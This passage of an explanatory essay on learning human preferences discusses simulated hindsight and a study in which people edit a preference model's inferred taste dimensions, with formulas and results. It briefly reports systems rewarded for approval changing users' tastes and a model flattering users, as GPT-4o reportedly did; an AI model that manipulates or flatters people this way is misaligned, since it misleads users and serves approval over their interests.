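The clip reader's case is harder. A simulation could show the reader that another month of clips would mean forty hours of watching, two finished articles and slightly less sleep. The reader would still have to decide whether that was a good month. Their answer might change if the simulation also included the jokes they would share with friends, so whoever selects the consequences can influence the rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events will need simulations that adapt to the person and the context.

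Simulated hindsight has one advantage over real hindsight, which is that a person judging a forecast hasn't yet been changed by the experience it describes. After a real year of watching clips, a person may like them because the app has changed their tastes, and Carroll and colleagues showed that rewarding a system for that person's approval encourages it to change people. But neither kind of hindsight would help much with a false belief that no visible consequence contradicts, such as many of the conspiracy theories in the Claude conversations.

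### Editing what a system has inferred

A system can learn from ratings whether someone liked a result, but not which of its beliefs about the person was wrong. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) developed a method that lets people correct those beliefs directly.

A preference model usually represents each option as a long list of numbers, 4,096 in this case, that a reader can't interpret. The researchers therefore had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs. It condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, which for films included emotional depth and intensity of action. It also judged which films ranked higher on each dimension, so that the software could find the combination of numbers that best matched each dimension.

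After a person chooses between two films, the software picks the three dimensions on which the films differ most. For each one, it shows a statement of what it would infer from the choice, on a five-level scale from wanting to skip such films to loving them. In one version the person affirms or removes each statement, and in the other they can change its level.

The software averages these answers for each dimension and uses the result as a *prior*, an estimate that it departs from only as far as the choices require. It looks for the preferences θ that minimise

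error in predicting the choices + (λ/2) × |θ|² + (μ/2) × |θ − θ̄|²

where θ̄ is the estimate from the person's edits. The second term discourages extreme values, and μ sets how strongly the edits count. With μ at zero, the software ignores them.

The result is roughly a weighted average. Suppose someone's liking for action is 0.8 judging by their choices and 0.2 judging by their edits, and the edits count as much as five choices. The estimate is then about 0.5 after five choices and about 0.68 after twenty. In the experiments, too, edits helped most when the software had seen few choices. A system that kept old edits at full strength for years could cause the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

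Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Each participant made 20 choices. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other choices, with and without the edits.

About a third of the participants in each experiment made no edits. For them, a model restricted to the ten readable dimensions was more accurate than one restricted to ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. For the rest, the researchers measured how much the edits added to the model with readable dimensions. These participants also compared a profile of their preferences that used their edits with one that didn't, on a six-point scale where positive numbers meant they preferred the edited profile.

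| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, affirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change in accuracy, choose a level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |
| Preference for the edited profile, affirm or remove | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Preference for the edited profile, choose a level | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Every result was statistically significant except the 0.7-point fall in accuracy. The reported effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +0.7 points for that change, so affirming or removing statements about films probably improved accuracy little or not at all. Yet the same people clearly preferred the profile that used their edits.

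### Flattering edits or the wrong yardstick

The edits may have flattered people. Someone who keeps choosing action films might remove "loves intense action" and keep "likes emotional depth" because they prefer to see themselves that way. They would then recognise their own edits in the profile and like it better. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can sincerely defend a description that doesn't match what they chose. If the edits did flatter people, a system that measured its success by how much users liked their profiles would become less honest with them, much as GPT-4o did.

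Alternatively, choices may have been the wrong standard for judging the edits. In the film experiment, people chose which film they would rather watch "right now", so a tired participant might pick a comedy without having changed their mind about serious drama. An edit describes a more general taste, and could do so accurately while predicting the next choice badly. In the moral dilemmas, people chose which action was more ethical or understandable, which already requires a judgement. Choices and edits should therefore agree more closely there, and both kinds of edit did improve accuracy.

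Participants also rated predictions about pairs of options they had mostly not seen, chosen where possible so that the two models disagreed. They rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate, even for films. This slightly favours the second reading, since they were judging a particular film rather than a description of themselves. But they had just read both profiles and may have wanted to be consistent with the one they preferred.

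Edits made by choosing a level improved accuracy on films by 2.6 points, so they can't have been pure flattery, and the film choices can't have been an entirely unsuitable test of them. Affirming or removing statements may be too blunt. The software counts a removed statement as zero, so someone who hates action films can remove "loves intense action" but can't say that they hate them. Bluntness can't be the whole explanation, because affirming or removing worked better than choosing a level on the dilemmas.

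The researchers also measured preference and accuracy on different versions of the model. Participants judged profiles that the software produced during the session, with settings fixed in advance. The accuracy figures in the table come from settings that the researchers selected afterwards, which gave the edits less weight on the dilemmas.

I think the second reading is at least as plausible as the first for films, but this experiment can't show which is right, because both of its measures come from the same short session and nobody watched anything. Researchers could have each participant watch several films over the following month, some recommended only by the edited model and some only by the unedited one, without saying which is which. The day after each film, they would ask whether the participant was glad to have watched it. If participants were more often glad to have watched the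 edited model's films, their edits would have captured something that their choices missed. If not, they probably just preferred a more appealing picture of their own taste.
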